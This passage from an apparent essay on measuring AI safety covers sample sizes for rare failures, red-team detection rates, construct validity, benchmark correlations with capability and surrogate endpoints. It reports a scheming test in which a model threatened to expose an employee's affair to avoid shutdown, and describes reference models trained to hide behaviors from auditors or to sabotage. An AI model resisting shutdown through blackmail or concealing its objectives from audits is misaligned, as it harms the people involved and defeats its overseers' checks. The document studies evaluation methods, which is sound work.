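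The crisis chatbot's developer would need about 300,000 test conversations, none of them harmful, to support its claim of fewer than one harmful conversation in 100,000. That is three times the largest test that Kaur treats as feasible. For failures this rare, she advises developers to stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence. A stricter grader could partly solve the problem. If the company also counts replies that come close to encouraging self-harm, it will have more cases to count, and a test of ordinary size can measure how often they occur. The company then has to show that these near misses are correlated with replies that do encourage self-harm.

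Comparing the failure rates of two versions of a model takes more data than setting an upper bound on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting that a fix has halved a 1% failure rate. With 520 prompts, the chance is under 23%. A developer could easily run a popular benchmark before and after an effective fix and see no convincing difference.

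People often misread the ceiling as an estimate. A developer who multiplies 0.57% by a million conversations gets about 5,700 harmful ones, but the clean run only fails to rule that number out; it gives no reason to expect it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a 95% bound chosen out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in a later prediction or decision. They recommend starting from what is already known about the event and carrying the full range of uncertainty forward. That is good advice when earlier data exist, such as failure counts from a similar model. When little is known, the starting assumptions can dominate the answer, so readers should also see the raw count and the ceiling.

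### When a clean run outweighs a failure

It is tempting to think that one observed failure always counts for more than any number of clean trials. Kaur shows that this depends on how common the failure is. If a model produces one failure in n trials, the likelihood ratio is:

(p₁ / p₀) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor comes from the trial that failed and the second from the trials that didn't. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 1.54, so a single failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by that much. A run with no failures would have divided those odds by 1.3, which makes the failure the stronger evidence.

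When the failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14. A run with one failure still divides them by almost 7, because one failure is closer to the number expected at the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and a model that fails half as often should produce between two and three.

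In a test of 520 prompts, a clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher of the two failure rates being compared is about one in 750. Above that rate, the clean run is stronger evidence. At about one in 375 or higher, a single failure no longer counts against the model. Both thresholds are lower for longer tests.

All this applies to comparing one rate with half that rate, which is often the wrong comparison for a serious harm. Suppose the company wants to know whether its chatbot encourages self-harm in one crisis conversation out of 1,000 or in one out of 100,000. If it runs 520 realistic conversations and the chatbot encourages self-harm in one of them, the odds shift about sixtyfold toward the higher rate. A clean run would have shifted them less than twofold toward the lower rate. So the popular intuition is right in the cases that prompt it, where the acceptable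 rate is so low that even one failure would be very unlikely in a test of this size.

### Why a red team's success rate is not enough

A red team that searches cleverly can get much stronger evidence from far fewer trials. But it has to know how often its procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, which is its detection rate, and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one.

Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If unsafe models respond harmfully to one benchmark prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models to one in 2,000, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to shift the odds as much.

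Suppose that a second procedure also finds harm in 90% of unsafe models, but finds it in 85% of acceptable ones too, perhaps because its grader marks harmless answers as harmful. When this procedure finds nothing, the ratio is 0.10/0.15, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of only 1.5. Five independent clean campaigns with it would lower the odds less than one clean campaign with the first procedure. Its positive findings are also weak evidence, raising the odds by about 6%, compared with ninefold for the first procedure.

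Both red teams could truthfully report a 90% success rate against unsafe models. Their success rates against acceptable models would distinguish them, but reports of attack success usually leave those out.

Published success rates can also be hard to compare because studies calculate them differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some studies count each attempt separately, while others make many attempts and keep the best. An attack that works on 1% of attempts will work at least once in 100 independent attempts about 63% of the time, so the same attack on the same model could be reported as succeeding 1% or 63% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to comparing the three-year survival rate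 under one treatment with the two-year rate under another, which no medical journal would accept as proof that either treatment is better.

### Reference models

Evaluators have to measure a test's detection rate, usually by running the test on a reference model known to have the fault and counting how often the test detects it. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rates. For the crisis chatbot, the company could train a version that becomes more agreeable as a conversation goes on, then run both the 1,000 blunt prompts and the long simulated conversations on it. If the blunt prompts detected the fault 2% of the time and the long conversations detected it 85% of the time, the company would know to give much more weight to a clean result from the long conversations.

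The model assumed to be sound also needs checking. Anthropic tested Bloom, its tool for automated behavioral tests, on ordinary Claude models and on versions instructed to show one of ten odd behaviors. Bloom distinguished the altered version from the ordinary one in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion. Staff read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself at similar rates. If they had assumed the ordinary model was sound, they would have blamed the tool.

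The largest set of detection rates comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They built 56 reference models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or flattery of the user, and trained each model not to admit to its behavior. An automated investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best added tool, in which a second model writes many varied passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

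Suppose an audit had those detection rates and never flagged a sound model. If the model had a 50% chance of having a hidden fault before the audit, a clean result would still leave a 39% chance at the lower detection rate and a 30% chance at the higher one, which is little reassurance. Sheshadri and colleagues' results don't show how often a real audit would flag a sound model, because the investigator had to submit ten guesses every time and could never report finding nothing.

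The averages also hide large differences between behaviors. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but models that defer to the user in only 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from a tool that holds multi-turn conversations, it identified the deferential models in 41 runs, although its average over all the behaviors fell to 30.9%. A company worried about a chatbot that ends up agreeing with a suicidal user should prefer the multi-turn tool despite its lower average.

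Detection rates also depend on how the developer made the reference model. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that learned their behavior from written descriptions and received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. It lost most of its advantage on models that learned from example conversations and received the tougher training. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may not resemble the faults in either group. This is Cartwright's worry about carrying a result from one setting to another. The sensible response is to use several reference models, made in different ways, and report the worst detection rate along with the average.

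However, even one reference model can expose a bad test. Anthropic trained and released a model with the hidden objective of exploiting biases in the system that scores answers during training. The model hides this objective from automated red-teaming, so an evaluator who relied on that method would get a clean result from a model known to have the fault. In January 2026 Anthropic also reported that, in a check of its own release process, its audit methods could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. Subtle sabotage is harder to catch and needs reference models of its own.

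If a model behaves differently when tested, a clean result is weaker evidence, because the detection rate measured on a reference model will be too high for the model being evaluated.

### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

The formulas assume independent trials, but benchmarks often consist of a few dozen requests, each paraphrased many times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the later versions provide less evidence than the first.

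Kaur borrows a correction from survey research. If the prompts come in families of m members, and ρ measures how closely results within a family go together (0 for no connection, 1 for identical results), the effective number of trials is:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a ρ of 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the benchmark is equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. By the rule of three, a run with no failures then puts the ceiling on the failure rate at about 2%, compared with 0.57% from the raw count. If every prompt in a family always gave the same result, the 520 prompts would be equivalent to only 21. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly for any published bound, though either method raises the ceiling.

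Developers can also leave it unclear what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is the 2023 report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. The report gives enough information to estimate the share of troublesome prompts at between 0.33% and 3.09%. It doesn't give enough to work out the share of harmful responses, which is more relevant to users because they receive individual responses.

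The inflation can be much worse in red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different expert or a fresh attempt that shares nothing with the first.

Even a large number of attacks can also be concentrated on a few kinds of harm, with no trials of others. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six red-team exercises, including one whose organizers released 38,961 recorded attacks. Some participants, short of time, kept returning to kinds of harm that were easy to produce. Feffer and colleagues warn that such teams may leave harder kinds untested.

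### Finding an ability and failing to find one

Some tests look for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, rather than for a failure that happens at some rate. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that the model has the ability. Kaur points out that if a procedure produces a spurious demonstration 1% of the time and a capable model always passes, a reproduced success is 100 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it (a likelihood ratio of 100).

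A failed attempt to bring out an ability is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may not have found the way to bring it out. Kaur puts the ratio for a null result at about 1, however many prompts the evaluator uses. That is fair for a fixed list of prompts that would rarely reveal the ability even in a model that has it, but too pessimistic for a skilled team that has measured its own detection rate. If the team brings out the ability in nine out of ten reference models that have it, its failure to do so with a new model is evidence that the new model lacks it, provided that the ability is no harder to bring out in the new model than in the reference models.

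An evaluator can miss an ability because the instructions are vague, or because the model gets one attempt at a task where a real attacker would make fifty. The evaluator may also ask for a plan in a chat window when a user would give the model a terminal, a search engine and a couple of days. Safety training can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses to write an attack looks the same as one that can't. Feffer and colleagues note that developers sometimes give expert red teams a version without the safeguards, which removes this ambiguity.

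*AuditBench* measures how much tools matter if we treat the investigator, rather than its targets, as the model being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator throughout. Its success rate at finding hidden behaviors rose from 35.5% with chat alone to 58.0% with a better tool, so a chat-only test would have understated its ability by more than a third. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the three techniques that later worked best, it did no better than with chat alone. It improved only when a second model generated varied inputs for it. One tool, meant to push the target toward honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

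Hidden behaviors in a target are different from dangerous skills, and the size of the effect will vary from task to task, but claims about either should be limited to the conditions tested. A test can support the claim that "the model could not move through the test network in 50 attempts, using these tools and this much expert help." The broader claim that "the model cannot move through a network" also covers tools and methods that nobody tried.

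### How far to trust the numbers

Kaur's formulas are old and simple, as she says, and the arithmetic isn't in doubt, but the inputs are less certain. In her audit of eight sets of tests, she assumed the same failure rates for every set, based on a few published estimates. The detection rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85 are illustrations, and no real red team has reported them. In practice, the rate on acceptable models may be the hardest to measure, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. If an evaluator can only put an upper limit on this rate, Kaur suggests using that limit, which may make a clean result look weaker than it is.

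Kaur's claim that no feasible benchmark can rule out very rare failures also assumes that trials are roughly independent. A search that adapts to each reply might find rare failures much faster than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur says this is the discovery that would move her boundary, and she considers it the most important open question about her results. The formulas also don't help if the test prompts differ from what users send, as she found when she compared benchmarks with real traffic. How much the evidence must shift the odds depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

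If the company misjudges the failure rate, its planned test will be the wrong size by the same factor. If it thinks its chatbot fails in one conversation out of 1,000 and the true rate is one in 10,000, it needs ten times as many clean conversations as it planned. Kaur accepts that her specific percentages depend on the rates she assumed. She still expects her broad conclusion to hold across the plausible range: current benchmarks are adequate at one failure in 100 and inadequate at one in 10,000.

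## Whether the score measures the property it is named after

A company could run 300,000 independent prompts through a test with a known detection rate and still mislead readers by calling the result "crisis safety". Readers will take that name to mean that the AI behaves well toward people in distress, but the prompts may measure something else. Psychologists have the same problem with "intelligence" and "anxiety", which nobody can observe directly. They call such a property a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after.

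Two American psychologists, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, gave the classic account of how to check whether a test measures the property it is named after in 1955. An engineer can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, but researchers have no better measure of anxiety to check a questionnaire against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed relying on theory. A theory of anxiety predicts observable differences between anxious people and others, and each prediction that holds is some evidence that the questionnaire measures anxiety. If high scorers sleep soundly and enjoy public speaking, either the questionnaire or the theory is wrong.

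Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, later argued that validity applies to how a score is interpreted and used, not to the test itself. He also described two ways a score can go wrong. It can miss part of the property it is meant to measure, as when a test made of 1,000 blunt prompts doesn't cover how a model responds to the fortieth message of a long conversation. It can also reflect something other than that property, as when a grader marks down a kind and sensible reply because it contains no standard refusal phrase.

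*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to AI and acknowledges that not everyone shares it. Denny Borsboom and colleagues, for instance, hold that a test is valid if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. The refusal rate does badly by that standard too. If a developer took a model that gives blanket refusals and retrained it to handle distress skillfully, its score could stay at 99%.

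### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the crisis chatbot's developer wants to name a new test's score "safe conduct toward a user in crisis". Clinicians could list the situations that belong under that name and check that the test includes them, including indirect hints, worries about a friend, and conversations that gradually become more troubling. Psychologists call this kind of coverage content validity. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing tests points out that slang, coded terms and crisis services differ between regions, so a test written for users in Ohio may cover users in Brazil poorly.

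The scores should also agree with other measures of the same property, which is called convergent validity. If experienced counselors read transcripts from ten models and rank them, the test should put the models in roughly the same order. Agreement with a second automated test would be weaker evidence, because both tests might have the same flaw.

Discriminant validity requires that the score not follow some other property too closely. If a mathematics exam ranks the ten models in the same order as the new test, the new test may just be measuring how clever a model is.

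Finally, when reviewers later read real conversations, they should find fewer harmful replies from the models that scored higher. This is called predictive validity. It is the most useful kind of validity for a release decision, but also the hardest to establish, because the failures are rare and the evidence arrives after the release.

A test can have one kind of validity without the others. For example, a well-designed set of scenarios is no use if the grader only checks for the word "sorry".

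### How often benchmark builders check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how often benchmark developers provide such evidence. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and automated screening reduced them to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models and answered 21 questions about each.

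About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested ("harmlessness" is an example). Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so I wouldn't read much into a difference of a few points, though 16% is low even allowing for that.

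Some of the faults are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, so a model can lose marks for a formatting error even when its answer is correct.

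Only 8% of those benchmarks concern alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as people intend. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks built specifically for safety. Of these 210, 170 (81%) cover only known risks that the designers defined in advance, and 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Just 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

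Pass-or-fail scoring counts a mildly insulting joke and a workable plan for an attack as one failure each, so a model that goes from twenty mild failures to ten grave ones will appear to have halved its risk. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to report severity as well, and to weight each kind of failure by how often it comes up in real use. Pass-or-fail scoring is still useful because the rule of three and the other formulas for runs with no failures depend on it.

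### Safety scores that follow general ability

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues popularized the word "safetywashing" for passing off a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. They compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a single score for overall capability and found a strong correlation on many of the benchmarks. A developer could improve its results on such a benchmark by training a larger model, without doing any safety work, and report the improvement as progress on safety.

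In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or no longer separated the models, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models. The rank correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if they put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Benchmarks that share a label, such as "bias" or "reasoning", should correlate more with each other than with the rest.

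Benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with other benchmarks of the same label, so a buyer who picks the least biased model on one benchmark may find it near the bottom on another. "Bias" may cover several distinct things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was negative, so the 2024 finding needs refining to say that a safety score can either rise or fall as capability increases.

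This happens with BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. A typical question states that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't include enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. On average, the correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the correlation between BBQ accuracy and other bias benchmarks (95% interval: 0.07 to 0.23). Commercial developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

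Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the grader was a much better predictor of their agreement than whether they shared a label.

Even when two safety tests do agree, general ability may be the reason. Suppose their correlation with each other is 0.6, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with a capability score. The partial correlation, which estimates how far the tests would agree among equally capable models, is:

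(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.04 / 0.36 ≈ −0.11

So the agreement disappears. Desai and colleagues did not correct for this, but suggest doing so in future work. They also excluded multi-turn tests, so their results can't establish how well tests of long conversations measure what they are meant to.

A correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is invalid, though. Recognizing the warning in "I've been giving my things away" takes understanding, and more capable models may be better at it. Reference models offer a more direct check. A capable model and a copy trained to drift have about the same general ability, so a difference between their scores must come from something else.

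### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim and ask how far it goes beyond what was measured. In their example, a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, because the skills overlap. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons as well as a human expert, since human reasoning also includes common sense and adapting to new situations.

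They distinguish a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct, which an evaluator can only infer. The larger the gap between what somebody measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. Applied to the crisis chatbot's 99% refusal rate, the approach gives something like this:

| Claim | How it goes beyond the 1,000 prompts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The new version refused 990 of these prompts | It doesn't | An accurate count |
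| It refuses nearly all blunt requests for help with self-harm | Other requests of the same type | Prompts that represent such requests |
| It does so in the phone app | Another setting | Results from the app |
| It behaves safely toward users in crisis | A construct | All four kinds of evidence described above |
| Fewer users will come to harm | An outcome outside the model | A demonstrated link between the score and harm |

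This approach is attractive because it rarely requires discarding a result. A benchmark that doesn't measure reasoning can still support a narrower claim, so an evaluator with a weak test and no time to build a better one can limit the claim to what the test shows. Biologists do the same. Batalis describes a paper reporting that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. The cells might be making as much as ever and breaking it down faster. The experiment supports the safer claim that treated cells contain less of the protein.

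### Refusal rate

In its November 2026 post on building safety evaluations, Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as one that measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Refusing sometimes makes harm least likely, but it may not when someone needs to know a safe dose of a medicine or is in crisis.

The obvious fix is to add harmless prompts and count how many the model refuses. This would expose a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones, since its refusals don't depend on what the user asked. Desai and colleagues found that the two rates were strongly correlated, with models that refused more harmful requests tending to refuse more harmless ones too. Developers need to report both rates, because a developer who publishes only the first may have raised it by making the model refuse more harmless requests.

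A chatbot can score perfectly on both rates by answering every harmless question and giving the same stock reply to every request for help with self-harm. Testing for Anthropic's point about people in crisis therefore requires a third measurement, of what the reply contains. The company takes a similar position on biology and cybersecurity. Ryan reports that it wants models to help with legitimate requests in these fields while withholding operational details.

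Grading replies is harder than counting refusals. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance suggests splitting a broad judgment into separate pass-or-fail questions. For the crisis chatbot, graders might ask whether it gave information about methods, whether it recognized the danger, and whether it steered the user toward a person who could help. The guidance also tells evaluators to check automated graders against human experts and warns against letting a model grade itself or a closely related model.

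Scores for Anthropic's models from 2025 show that the gap between two models can depend greatly on which property an evaluator measures. Anthropic reported that on single requests involving clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.5, 98.6%. Both refused almost no harmless requests. In longer conversations, however, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 86%.

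### Attack success rate

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful response. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a difference between two such rates means that one system is safer than another. Suppose one jailbreak succeeds in 65% of attempts and another in 40%. Someone who concludes that the first jailbreak is better is making a claim about attacks that nobody has run yet. That claim compares the two jailbreaks' underlying probabilities of success, which the observed rates only estimate.

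They allow the comparison under two conditions. One is conceptual coherence, which requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. To define such a probability, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and how often, what resources they have, and how to combine repeated attempts.

It's easy to break this condition by accident. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 5% of the time when the goal is self-harm content and 40% when the goal is hacking. A red team that devotes 80% of its attacks to self-harm and the rest to hacking will report a success rate of 12%, while a team with the reverse split will report 33%. If the developer hires the second team a year after the first, it may conclude that an unchanged model has become nearly three times as vulnerable.

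The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each observed rate has to be a sound estimate of its underlying probability. Errors often come from the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose attacks on two models succeed 10% of the time, and a judge recognizes 90% of the successes on both. One model refuses tersely, and the judge wrongly counts 2% of the failed attacks on it as successes. The other explains at length why it won't help, and the judge wrongly counts 20%. The reported rates will be 10.8% and 27% even though the true rates are equal, and a larger sample would make the evaluator more confident in the false difference.

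A score can also be precisely defined and still measure the wrong property. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who defines undesirable behavior as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and then measures it perfectly. They note that most jailbreak studies treat refusal as safety, a definition that other researchers increasingly question. For the crisis chatbot, a low attack success rate would mean that determined users struggle to extract harmful material. The company would still have to find out how the chatbot treats a distressed user who isn't attacking it.

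### Searching for failures and supporting a claim

All this advice starts with a named property or failure, but the worst failure may be one that nobody has thought to name. Yu and colleagues' counts lend this worry some support. They found 170 benchmarks limited to known risks, 33 designed to find new forms of anticipated risks, and five covering problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom tested as safety risks. Only two were designed to find failures that nobody had foreseen, such as the herding that can emerge when many AI agents interact.

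That is a good argument for spending more on open-ended searches, but not for accepting vaguer claims. Testers run an exploratory test to find failures, and they can change the scenario, the tools and even the goal as they go. They run a confirmatory test to support a claim, so they fix the claim, the scenarios and the scoring rule before they see any results. OpenAI uses exploratory tests to develop confirmatory ones. When its auditing agents discover a failure that its fixed tests missed, staff validate the finding and build a fixed test for it.

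Reporting an exploratory result as if it were confirmatory misleads readers. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in each of 200 scenarios, and testers run every scenario ten times. There is about a 90% chance that at least one scenario will produce three or more failures. If the testers publish only that one, readers will think the model fails at least 30% of the time in that scenario. New runs of the same scenario would bring the figure back toward 5%.

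This distinction was central to a 2025 dispute over tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers. Anthropic researchers had given models access to a fictional employee's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until it happened. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute complained that many scheming tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. It compared them with 1970s research in which excited scientists overinterpreted chimpanzees' use of signs.

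The researchers replied that extreme demonstrations help identify real dangers. I agree, but estimating how often a model would attempt blackmail in an ordinary office requires a different study, with scenarios chosen in advance and a comparison condition in which the model has nothing to gain.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, proposes that outside evaluators working inside AI companies focus on trying to verify or falsify the companies' stated safety claims. These evaluators would still need time for open-ended searching, or they would miss the same problems as whoever wrote the claims.

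A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how often the search detects faults that are present. Nobody can build a reference model to measure that rate for a fault nobody has imagined. A partial solution is for one team to plant faults and keep them secret from the team that searches. Only the searchers don't foresee these faults, but the share they find gives some idea of how often they find things they weren't looking for.

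### When the audit is wrong

An audit of a benchmark is also a test, and it can fail in the same ways. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a common, inexpensive method in which auditors edit a benchmark's questions. Rewording a question without changing its meaning should leave the model's score the same, while changing the property the question is about should, on most benchmarks, change the score. They tested this method on five safety benchmarks and two small open models, using 200 questions from each benchmark, and recorded what went wrong.

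On two of the benchmarks, one type of edit never reached the program that scored the answers. An earlier check of a different part of the software had found almost no problems. On one of those benchmarks, another program could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong.

These bugs can make a benchmark look better than it is. Li and colleagues divided the effect of meaningful edits by the effect of superficial ones, using a divisor of at least 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the true effects are 0.06 and 0.05, a ratio of only 1.2. If the superficial edits never reach the scorer, their measured effect is zero, so the divisor becomes 0.01 and the ratio rises to 6. While fixing one bug of this type, Li and colleagues introduced another that also reduced measured effects to zero. They caught it only by inspecting the raw output.

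The ratio can also mislead even when the software works. On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer whichever group a question mentions, so a low ratio might mean either that the benchmark is broken or that the model is fair.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks that Li and colleagues propose, but none could have, because they hadn't yet implemented two of the checks. One case study also can't show how common such bugs are in other people's audits. Still, an auditor can guard against many of them by planting a fault, a method that also works for models. If the auditor scrambles a benchmark's answer key and the audit returns the same favorable verdict, then the verdict on the original benchmark is very weak evidence of its quality.

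## From a measured proxy to harm in the world

A benchmark can accurately measure a property that doesn't predict harm. Developers often have to measure a proxy in place of a harm that is rare, distant or unsafe to produce. They hope that fewer people will be hurt when the proxy improves. Doctors relied on the same hope in the 1980s, and a large trial showed that they were wrong.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. Patients with these extra beats had a higher risk of death, so it seemed obvious that a drug that suppressed the beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea. According to a registry record reproduced by Veeva, 27 clinical centers began randomizing patients in June 1987. The researchers first gave the drugs openly to find out whose extra beats they suppressed. Only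 patients who responded entered the trial itself, in which neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting a drug or a placebo.

In April 1989 the researchers stopped using two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them had died. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Those are death rates of 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients taking them died from it, compared with 16 on placebo.

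The measurement was not at fault. The drugs had already suppressed extra heartbeats in every patient in the trial, so by that measure the treatment was almost completely successful.

### When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

In medical statistics, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that substitutes for the outcome patients care about. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gave the first formal definition. Under that definition, a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

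Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let f(T | Z) be the probability distribution of the outcome given the treatment. Buyse and Molenberghs express Prentice's criteria as four conditions:

1. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T). The treatment affects the outcome.
2. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T). The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S). For somebody who knows the surrogate, learning which treatment a patient had adds nothing to the prediction.

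Prentice was mostly concerned with how long patients survive, so he wrote the last condition in terms of death rates. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) writes it as λ_T(t | S(t), Z) = λ_T(t | S(t)), where λ_T(t) is the death rate at time t among patients still alive and S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to then.

This last condition is the hardest to meet. For example, suppose the company retrains the crisis chatbot to stop giving out information about methods of self-harm, and the share of crisis conversations containing such information falls from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that 5 in 1,000 conversations with this information end in harm, and 1 in 1,000 without it. If nothing else changes, the overall rate of harm falls from 1.4 to 1.08 per 1,000 conversations.

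But perhaps the retraining also makes the chatbot curt, and some users give up on it and talk to nobody. If harm after conversations without method information rises to 2 in 1,000, the overall rate rises to 2.06 per 1,000, even though the proxy has improved fivefold. The fourth condition fails because the rate of harm among conversations without method information depends on which version of the chatbot the user had.

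Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. The number of cigarettes smoked could be used to compare two anti-smoking courses, but would be useless for comparing two pills meant to prevent lung cancer.

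AI developers should expect the same limitation. Scores on a biology quiz might track danger fairly well across models trained on increasing amounts of text. If a developer then removes virology papers from the training data, the score will drop, but the danger may not, because a user can find the papers and paste them into the conversation.

### Why the criteria are hard to use

Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, discuss cases like CAST, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it can arise in several ways. The treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the curt chatbot does. Or a third factor may drive both the surrogate and the outcome. If severe heart damage causes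 both extra beats and sudden deaths, suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. A treatment may also improve the surrogate in one group of patients and the outcome in a different group. The CAST researchers could not explain how their drugs had caused deaths.

Randomization doesn't remove the problem of a third factor, because a trial can randomly assign the treatment but not the surrogate, which researchers measure only after treatment has begun.

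In a paper quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, Berger points out that Prentice's main criterion guarantees an inference in only one direction. If the treatment affects the outcome, it must also affect the surrogate. But people usually want to infer an effect on the outcome from an effect on the surrogate, and the criterion doesn't guarantee that. For example, a drug might move some patients from moderate to low risk and others from moderate to high, which would change the surrogate but leave the average death rate the same. Prentice knew about such cases. He excluded them by assumption and said that the assumption would need defending.

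The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Statisticians now prefer to pool many trials with data on both the surrogate and the outcome, and estimate how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. Weir and Taylor describe a measure of this, R²_trial, which ranges from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction).

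Pooling data works for heart drugs because hospitals record deaths. There are no comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks, so evaluators can at best check a proxy that is easy to measure against one that is harder to measure but closer to the harm.

### A ladder of evidence about biological misuse

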